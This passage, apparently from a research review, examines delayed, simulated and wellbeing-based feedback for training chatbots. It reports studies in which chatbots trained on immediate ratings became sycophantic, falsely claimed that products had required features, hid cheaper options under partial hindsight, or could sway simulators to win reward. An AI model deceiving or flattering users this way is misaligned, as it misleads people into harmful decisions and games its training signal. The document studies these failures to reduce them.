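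The effective sample is even smaller than 71 pairs. If each rating counted as independent evidence, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would give a p-value far below 0.001. The test gives the reported 0.068 for four differences all in the same direction, so Gebreegziabher and colleagues probably averaged each participant's ratings before comparing them. That is a sensible way to handle repeated answers from the same people, but it leaves at most eight observations. They also ran five tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 23%.

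BITE had no comparison group of people who rated the same answer twice without an intervening event, and ratings drift even without one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then made the same 75 choices three days later without seeing their earlier ones. They favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Random drift can produce a downward trend, because someone who first gives the top score can only repeat it or go lower.

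The BITE study shows that a browser tool can collect paired ratings in daily life, and that people sometimes revise their ratings because of facts they learned later. It can't show how often chatbot users in general do this, or that trust usually falls.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Anthropic has far more ratings of its chatbot, Claude, but only one for each conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used them to study conversations that might disempower users. They looked for three patterns:

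- *Reality distortion*, as when the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is watching them.
- *Value judgment distortion*, as when a user lets the chatbot decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*, as when a user sends a partner messages that the chatbot has scripted.

According to Anthropic's summary, a Claude model graded about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for how likely they were to have these effects. It found severe potential for reality distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and action distortion in 1 in 6,000.

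Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants preferred replies that told them they were right.

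The researchers also looked in the conversations for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. Some users said they had sent the chatbot's messages to a partner or relative, adding remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me." The share of thumbs-ups fell well below average in conversations with signs of action or value judgment distortion, but stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of the belief, and most said they still believed it rather than expressing regret.

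Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see such conversations at the time and how they see them afterwards. The data only weakly support this. Nobody rated the same conversation before and after acting, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The classifiers also identified distorted actions partly by looking for regret, and people who have just told a chatbot that they regret taking its advice tend to give it a thumbs-down. The exception has the same problem in reverse, because the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes." Users who acted on the advice and later regretted it, but didn't return to tell the chatbot, are missing from the low-rated group.

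Follow-up ratings reveal a mistake only if the user has come to see it as one. Someone who regrets sending a text message can report that a week later, but a user who now believes in a conspiracy theory will probably still be pleased with the chatbot that confirmed it, and may be more certain than before.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favoured these conversations, as users did. They took 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those that scored highest under a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for the score did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model did not favour such replies as strongly as raw thumbs-ups would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The researchers recommend exploring training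 methods that use long-term outcomes, and chatbots that periodically check in with their users.

### Regret in the personalization study

A five-day trial at Google DeepMind is one of the few large chatbot experiments to measure regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots and had them talk to it about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, one had a summary of a survey the participant had already completed, and one had no personal information. The analysis covered the 992 people who finished.

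Regret did not differ significantly between the groups. It was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the survey version than with the chatbot that had no personal information, and 0.08 higher with the memory version. According to a caption in the paper, which is less firm than the main text, the survey version "may increase" regret.

The result has little bearing on whether people regret taking a chatbot's advice, because Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether it had been right to share information about themselves, whether they regretted it, and whether they would do it again. Participants answered at the end of the fifth session, when any consequences of sharing were unlikely to have appeared. The closest daily question was whether they would act on what the chatbot had told them that day. The researchers could have asked on the second day whether participants had acted on the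 first day's advice, and how it went. A trial that already brings people back every day could collect follow-up ratings at little extra cost.

### What delay adds and what it costs

The main reason to wait before asking users for a rating is that they may learn something new. The estate agent needed to hear from the colleague to give a well-informed rating, and the delay mattered only because it left time for that.

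A delay also gives emotions time to fade, which should make praise less persuasive, but there is little evidence that this alone changes people's judgment. *Investigating Psychological Impact after Receiving Genetic Risk Results* describes a survey of people six weeks and six months after they learned their results. Excitement and distress both faded over that time, but average regret stayed low, falling only from 12.4 to 11.0 out of 100. The strongest feelings may already have passed by six weeks. Even so, the finding suggests that a longer wait adds little unless the user learns something during it.

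Knowing the outcome also distorts users' judgments. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes two such distortions. In hindsight bias, people who know what happened overestimate how likely it had seemed. In outcome bias, they judge the same decision to be worse because it ended badly. A founder whose business fails during an unforeseeable supply shortage might blame advice that was sound when she received it.

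Outcome bias does less damage to a reward model trained on many ratings than to any single judgment. Suppose that one kind of advice works out for 60 of every 100 people who follow it, and another kind for 45. Even if everyone rates the advice solely by the result, the better kind gets the higher average. Luck adds noise, so the developer needs more ratings, but it does not change which kind ranks higher. This reasoning fails if the two kinds of advice go to people in different situations, because even good advice to someone close to bankruptcy will often end badly.

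Collecting enough ratings is difficult because people have to answer twice. BITE obtained both ratings for only 39% of its captured conversations, even though its participants were paid and knew they were in a study. Ordinary users will answer less often, and those who have stopped using the chatbot may never see the question, which can bias the ratings as well as reduce their number. A developer would also have to limit how many questions it asks, as Kuaishou does.

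Event triggers also require access to users' private activity. BITE kept browsing history on the participant's computer and asked permission before sharing the part between the two ratings. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as choosing individual pages. A commercial chatbot that read its users' email to check whether they had taken its advice would require much more trust. A timer avoids that intrusion, but the developer still has to keep the conversation until the user answers. Sharma and colleagues used thumbs-rated conversations for their historical analysis because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period.

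### When the user never sees the alternative

Follow-up ratings work best when the user can compare the answer with what happened. A user can check whether the code ran, whether the hotel cost what the chatbot said, or whether a policy was still in force. The meal-kit founder can check one part of her plan by counting how many of the 400 subscribers have signed up after three months. For questions like these, the chatbot can ask whether anything in its reply turned out to be wrong. The user's mood affects that answer less than it affects a satisfaction rating.

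Asking a user whether she should have quit her job is different, because she sees only one of the two outcomes. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on fertility decisions around cancer treatment, defines regret as a person's distress at realizing or imagining that another choice would have left them better off. It also distinguishes regret about having decided badly from regret that another option would have had a better result. A standard scale measures regret with questions about whether people made the right decision and would make it again, and the DeepMind trial's questions about sharing information closely follow its wording. To answer such questions, someone who left a partner or turned down a job has to imagine how her life would have gone if she had chosen differently.

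Follow-up ratings are better at penalizing encouragement that ends in visible failure than at rewarding a warning that prevented it. If a chatbot flatters a founder into quitting her job and her business fails, she will see the failure and probably give the chatbot a lower rating. If it persuades her to keep her job, she may never learn that the business would have failed, and may even feel that the chatbot talked her out of her one chance. Showing her a simulation of what would have happened if she had quit would let her compare the two outcomes, but only if the simulation were accurate.

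## Showing raters a simulated outcome first

A developer could get hindsight feedback on the meal-kit founder's question by simulating what happens next, which takes minutes instead of months and puts nobody's savings at risk. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A language model plays a user who talks to the chatbot, acts on the conversation, and sees what followed before giving a rating.

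### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide time into a conversation, which ends at step T, and a later period in which the person acts. The user's utility is what she gains in the later period:

U = the expected sum of γ^t r(s_t, a_t) over t = T+1, T+2, …

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what she does, and r is how much the result is worth to her. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later results count for less. The chatbot's words affect this sum only by changing what she does.

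Someone who rates the chatbot immediately has to guess the sum. Her guess is the foresight value, which takes the future states from her own beliefs at the end of the conversation, which the chatbot has just influenced. The hindsight value uses what actually happens after she acts, or the output of a simulator (a "world model") that does not rely on the chatbot's claims.

Suppose that quitting her job is worth 10 to the founder if the business succeeds and −3 if it fails, and that keeping the job is worth 0. The real chance of success is 10%, so the expected value of quitting is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. A flattering answer convinces her that the chance is 60%, so she quits. Her foresight value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, but the hindsight value is −1.7. After a candid answer she keeps her job, and both values are 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the flattering answer, while hindsight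 ratings favour the candid one.

If the chatbot flattered her even more and she came to believe the chance was 90%, the foresight value would rise to 8.7, but the hindsight value would still be −1.7. The chatbot can improve its hindsight score only by leading her to a better decision, not by raising her hopes.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how far ahead the rater needs to see. If she sees N steps past the conversation, her estimate of how much better one chatbot is than another will be off by at most γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a single step. This bound shrinks towards zero as N grows. It covers only the error from leaving out what happens after the simulation stops, not errors in the simulation itself.

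### The shopping task

The main experiments used an imaginary online shop with ten kinds of product, such as televisions and dishwashers. Each product had eight features, and the chatbot's information about each feature was positive, negative or missing. The customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, saw three options, sometimes with their prices, but not their features. It had one absolute requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. After questioning the chatbot, it bought one of the options or nothing.

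In one scenario, a customer required a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, and the customer bought the cheaper of those two. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings explained that none did, and the customer bought nothing.

To produce hindsight ratings, the system tells the simulated customer whether the purchased item has the required feature. The customer then judges the service, taking the purchase into account. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on these judgments in two ways. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), they trained a reward model on the judgments and then trained the chatbot to raise the score that model gave it, as in standard RLHF. With direct preference optimization (DPO), they trained the chatbot without a reward model, making the preferred answers more likely than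 the rejected ones. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on judgments that the simulated customers made before learning the outcome.

A separate utility score measures how well each customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. A suitable item scores 1 if price doesn't matter. If price matters, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable item costs $800 scores 0.8.

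The results for Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, were as follows, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Judgments used in training | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. That share follows from the utility of −0.71, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero.

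A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate ratings had changed another model, Llama-3-8b. When the chatbot's information showed that a product lacked the requested feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after training. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The team also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The larger rise when information was missing is worrying for advice about the future, because nobody knows whether the founder will find her 400 subscribers.

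Hindsight training still left the chatbot some reason to mislead customers. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot presented the $950 model as the only one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81 (770/950). In this "partial hindsight" version, the customer learns only about the item it bought, so it could not discover that it had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tested "oracle hindsight," which reveals everything, and found little average difference between the two.

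### The study with 200 people

To test whether the gains would carry over to real people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each one a shopping scenario with a required feature. Half used a version of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with DPO on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while those who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The study calculated the regret rate from these choices.

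| Measure | Immediate-rating training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots got almost the same first ratings, so an A/B test based on those ratings would have missed that one left people worse off and the other helped them. Immediate satisfaction was barely lower with the hindsight chatbot, which matters to a company worried about losing users.

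Although the simulated customers in training were language models, real people benefited too. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 human participants in all ten scenarios.

The study had 200 participants but was narrow. It used only ten scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so many participants judged the same few answers. The immediate-rating chatbot gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the hindsight chatbot in none, which explains much of the difference between them. Participants took a median of just under five minutes and never used the product or spent their own money on it, so the second rating shows how people react on learning that a chatbot misled them about an imaginary purchase.

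### Sycophancy outside the shop

A model trained only on shopping might learn to be honest only about products. Liang and colleagues tested for this with TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests. Its sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, so a lower score is better. The model scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training.

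The scores fall in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small. Hindsight training cut the score by less than 3% of its starting value, so it did little to stop the model from adapting its answers to the user. The order was the same on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize false statements. Accuracy on its question-answering part was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.58 after hindsight training, so the main benefit of hindsight training there was avoiding the drop that immediate ratings caused.

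In the 2026 version of *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues report that the method also worked in simulations of restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing online courses. As in the shop simulation, a list of hidden features determines whether the user got what they wanted.

### Keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation

The argument for hindsight assumes that the chatbot can influence the outcome only through the user's decision. This holds in the shop because calling a television 8K doesn't change its entry in the product table. No such table exists for most advice, so a language model would have to predict the outcome from text.

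The simulator's input needs to include the fact that the founder quit her job and details of her plan and savings, but not the chatbot's comment that her idea was original. If the input includes the whole conversation, that praise may make the forecast more optimistic, and training would then reward the chatbot for influencing the simulator instead of the user.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* shows how easily a design can lose this separation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a language model a user's request and the chatbot's answer, and ask it to predict a chain of events that might follow. The model labels each event by likelihood, severity and timing, then describes how it would affect groups such as small business owners. The chatbot revises its answer using this feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the revised version. The method beat other approaches on several safety benchmarks, but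 those benchmarks don't test whether the predicted events would have occurred. A persuasive answer could also bias the forecast in its favor, because the predictor reads the full answer.

### How accurate the simulation must be

Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training still helped when the small model being trained ran the simulation itself. Utility under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B ran it. This is encouraging, but the shop is easy to simulate. As they describe the procedure, the system supplies the true facts about the purchase, so the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of forecasting.

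In the founder's case, the simulator has to estimate the chance that her business will succeed. With the payoffs above, quitting is the better choice if that chance exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. A simulator that estimated 15% instead of the true 10% would still favour the candid answer. One that estimated 30%, perhaps because its training data covered more successful businesses than failed ones, would value quitting at 0.9 and reward the chatbot for encouraging her. It would make the same mistake about every similar founder, so collecting more simulated ratings would not help.

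Random errors do less harm. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model that predicts the results of AI experiments supplied the reward for a second model that proposed them. The predictor picked the better of two proposals only 61–69% of the time, but that was enough to guide training. Repeatedly recalibrating it with results from real experiments kept its comparisons reliable and limited how much it overestimated proposals as the second model changed. A simulator of people's lives would need similar corrections from real follow-up ratings, but some of those ratings would be missing, and the results of a career change can take far longer to appear than those of an AI experiment.

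Longer simulations leave out less of the future but are harder to make accurate. By the formula for the error, a simulation of N steps can leave out as much as γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in value. If the founder discounts the future by 10% a month, a 12-month simulation leaves out up to 25% (0.9^13). At a discount of 1% a month, it leaves out up to 88%. Each added step also gives the simulator another chance to be wrong. If each monthly step has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is 54%.

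### Simulated users in longer conversations

Many developers now train chatbots on whole conversations with simulated users. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by simulating possible continuations of the conversation and averaging their results. The score combines task success, a penalty for length and a language model's judgment of the interaction. This can reward a useful question that delays the final answer, such as what tone an article should have. In a study of 201 people writing documents with a chatbot, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

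*CollabLLM* simulates the conversation to its end but not what happens afterwards. Its simulated user also sees every answer. The method can still measure real success because its tasks have checkable results, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. A question about whether to quit a job has no reference answer, so the reward would depend mostly on how well the conversation seemed to go.

The problem is clearest where the reward is the simulated user's mood. *RLVER* (2025) trains chatbots to be empathetic by updating a simulated user's emotion score after each reply and using the final score as the reward. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. These are reasonable goals for comforting someone, but a founder who has just heard that her plan is brilliant will also end the conversation happy. A longer conversation doesn't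 help if she learns nothing from outside it, because her mood still reflects what Liang and colleagues call foresight value.

Simulated users can also help a company train a chatbot to sell better. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator built from real customer dialogues, along with a benchmark that measures both persuasion and answer quality. Better answers did not necessarily produce more sales. A company that rewarded simulated purchases might therefore train its chatbot to persuade rather than inform. The customers in *RLHS* also make purchases, but they judge the chatbot only after finding out what they bought.

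Even a well-chosen reward can fail if the simulated users don't behave like people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical chatbots with different simulators and tested them with 283 people. The usual simulator, a language model told to play a user, tends to be too cooperative and write unusually clear messages. The chatbot trained with it received higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained version 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the team instead trained the simulator on real users' messages, the figure was 58.1%.

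The chatbots trained with role-played users also did poorly when Suh and colleagues paired them with a different simulator. A developer could therefore run a simple test for gaming by keeping one simulator out of training and checking whether the gains hold with it. In a separate comparison on real users' requests, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for maths and coding but a large difference for creative writing. Personal advice is probably closer to creative writing, because it also depends on understanding what the user wants.

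Making simulated users more difficult isn't enough either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that training with users who reveal less information did not produce chatbots that served such users better. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simulated users to stay in character, but a consistent character can still be unrealistic.

### A relationship or a year of someone's life

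Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to break off contact with her sister after a quarrel. The simulator would have to predict the sister's reaction using only the woman's account. If the woman wrongly believes that her sister is malicious, the simulated sister will probably be malicious too, and the simulated year might confirm the woman's belief. Hiding the chatbot's answer from the simulator doesn't correct this, because the mistake was already in the question.

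Someone must also decide how good the simulated year was. Liang and colleagues suggest building personalized models because users differ in their preferences and tolerance for risk, and so can value the same outcome differently. A personalized model could learn that one founder values independence more than a steady salary. It would have more trouble predicting how she will feel about that choice after a year, when her priorities may have changed, possibly because of the chatbot.

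Some parts of these questions can still be checked. A simulation can work out when the founder's savings will run out if she sells no boxes, or whether a tenant who moves out next month will owe rent on two flats. Training a chatbot on such outcomes would encourage it to mention them, but might also teach it to neglect outcomes that are hard to score, such as whether someone will be lonely.

Simulation has two advantages over asking the user later. It can run the same decision many times, so one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the rating. It can also show a simulated founder the outcome of each option, so she can give the chatbot credit for a warning that spared her a loss.

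However, nobody can check the future that the real founder didn't choose. If she keeps her job, a developer can ask her how the year went and correct the simulation of that choice, but can't use her answers to find errors in the simulation of quitting. The closest check is to see what happened to similar people who quit, although they may have had more savings, better plans or paying customers already.

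## Using reported wellbeing as the measure

Random assignment solves this problem for groups of people, though not for the founder herself. A developer can run an A/B test and later ask everyone in it how their lives are going. Any difference between the groups beyond chance should come from the chatbot, so nobody has to judge its advice or imagine how the year would otherwise have gone.

### What the questionnaires ask

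Psychologists already have standard scales for measuring wellbeing. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should offer an optional chatbot mode trained for long-term wellbeing, and they name two scales that could help evaluate it. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The PERMA Profiler measures flourishing with questions answered from 0 to 10, mostly about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Chatbot trials have more often used short scales of mood, symptoms and loneliness.

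| Questionnaire | Sample item | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | Life as a whole |
| PERMA Profiler | "To what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" | Life in general |
| WHO-5 (general wellbeing) | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Past two weeks |
| PHQ-2 (depression) | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | Past two weeks |
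| ULS-8 (loneliness) | "I lack companionship" | No fixed period |

The same person can score high on one of these scales and low on another. If the founder keeps her job, she may sleep well and score high on the WHO-5 while rating her life as far from her ideal. If she quits, she may feel closer to her ideal but be anxious every day.

Platforms also run user-level surveys that ask about the product rather than the user's wellbeing. YouTube asks users to rate today's experience, and Facebook asks whether the company "cares about you." People can be delighted with a product that does nothing for the rest of their lives, so a rise in product satisfaction is not evidence of a rise in wellbeing.

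People also get used to changes. Anderson and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Ed Diener and others on this adaptation, and warn that short-term gains in wellbeing may not last. The founder might be thrilled by her first hundred subscribers in March but report her usual level of wellbeing again by September, even though the business is still growing. A developer therefore has to ask after the advice has had consequences but before people have grown used to them.

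People also rate their lives against a standard, and a chatbot can change that standard. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Those who talked to a neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Friends and relatives may have behaved as before but compared badly with a chatbot that always agreed. People who discussed a quarrel with the sycophantic chatbot may also have come away with a lower opinion of the other person. A questionnaire score alone can't show whether people's social lives got worse or their standards rose.

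Even so, asking about social life revealed a possible harm that an immediate approval signal would not have shown. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

### Randomized trials

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested directly whether a chatbot's advice improves people's lives. They recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen ninth talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. They were about as likely to follow high-stakes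 advice as low-stakes advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers to ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and a short depression scale, into a single wellbeing score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's change in wellbeing was 0.09 worse than the hobby group's. At the follow-up, it was only 0.02 worse, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Asking about wellbeing too soon can mislead, because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby, however good the advice is.

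Average wellbeing in both groups returned to roughly where it had started, so these scales detected no lasting gain from following the advice. The trial can't show that the advice did nothing, because it had no group without a chatbot. It also covered only one conversation, and a filter replaced replies it flagged as harmful before participants saw them.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

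At the end of the study, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, by 0.03, than those who chose their own. Users of the neutral voice were less lonely than text users by 0.04, and users of the engaging voice by 0.03. If these differences are points on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale, none is much more than 0.05 standard deviations.

Fang and colleagues adjusted their comparison of voice with text for how long people talked each day, so even that comparison is not a purely randomized result. Because people talked longer with a voice chatbot, the adjustment removes any effect that voice had by prolonging conversations. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample, but without a group that didn't use a chatbot, the team couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

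*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

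The most detailed of these trials measured people's enjoyment of a chatbot separately from their attachment to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in the open model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

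In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. A developer relying on first-session ratings would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a month later. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

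Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. They rose faster with the warm versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. By the end, users of the warm versions were also 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

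Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret without comparing the randomized groups, because ratings drift and some people would fit the pattern by chance. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

Despite these changes, warmth made no measurable difference to wellbeing. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the gap between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05). On loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10). A developer monitoring only these scales would have had no reason to worry about the warm versions. That might be right if the attachment is harmless, but a month may be too short for harm to show up on these scales.

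The topic of conversation mattered slightly. After a month, people assigned to discuss their emotions had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to discuss politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm. Their reason is that people who discussed politics for a month were better off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed emotions were about the same. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one study or the other, so the groups may have differed from the start.

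### What companion users report

Results look worse for chatbots when people choose how to use them. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topics but not the amount of use, so longer use might have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

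The same ambiguity can make a chatbot look good. In the UK trial, people who followed the chatbot's advice had gained 0.11 more in wellbeing by the follow-up than people who didn't. But the gap between those who followed its suggestions and those who didn't was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to change are more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better.

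Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. The survey measured wellbeing with one question each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Companionship was the main reason for using the service for 11.8% of users, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner." At the same intensity of use, people who used the service mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest, with a regression coefficient of −0.48. More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing (0.27), so time spent with a chatbot is not a reliable way to identify people with low wellbeing.

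Zhang and colleagues questioned each person once, and they state that they cannot tell whether using chatbots for companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek it out. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, which fits the second explanation. The study therefore can't support Stanford University's (2026) announcement that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse."

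In a follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether heavy use came before lower wellbeing. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end, after the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use. The two were linked indirectly, since heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. These indirect links were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing per standard deviation of use.

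However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who became depressed during the year might then have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot. Also, more than 60% of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and the researchers could correct for this only with a statistical model of who replies.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found signs that loneliness leads people to use chatbot companions and that using them makes people lonelier. If so, the difference in loneliness between companion users and other people overstates the harm done by the chatbots, because part of that difference existed before the users started.

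### What platforms found with larger samples

Social platforms can test changes on far more people than academic researchers can recruit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, significant changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks.

Facebook's best test followed its 2018 switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions," which favoured posts that led people to interact with each other. The company surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had the new ranking with a group it had kept off the recent changes for six months. It found no detectable difference in general wellbeing, although in another test of the new ranking that year, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

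Narrower questions have worked better than questions about general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative comparison with others fell by 2%, while general wellbeing stayed the same. One platform told the 2024 workshop that "a narrow scope works." It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but found it hard to raise teenagers' general wellbeing. A chatbot developer might learn more by asking whether users have quarrelled with a partner or lost sleep than by asking how satisfied they are with life.

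These experiments don't prove that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. They compare users who have a feature with users who don't, so they miss anything that reaches both groups, such as a change in what creators decide to post. Chatbot trials similarly miss effects on people outside the trial. If a chatbot persuades a man to leave his wife, a survey of its users will include him but probably not her.

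### How many answers a comparison needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups shows why such small effects are hard to detect:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of answers needed from each group, and d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a difference of 0.05, n is about 6,300. If only 5% of users answer, the developer has to give each version to about 125,000 people. Halving d quadruples both numbers.

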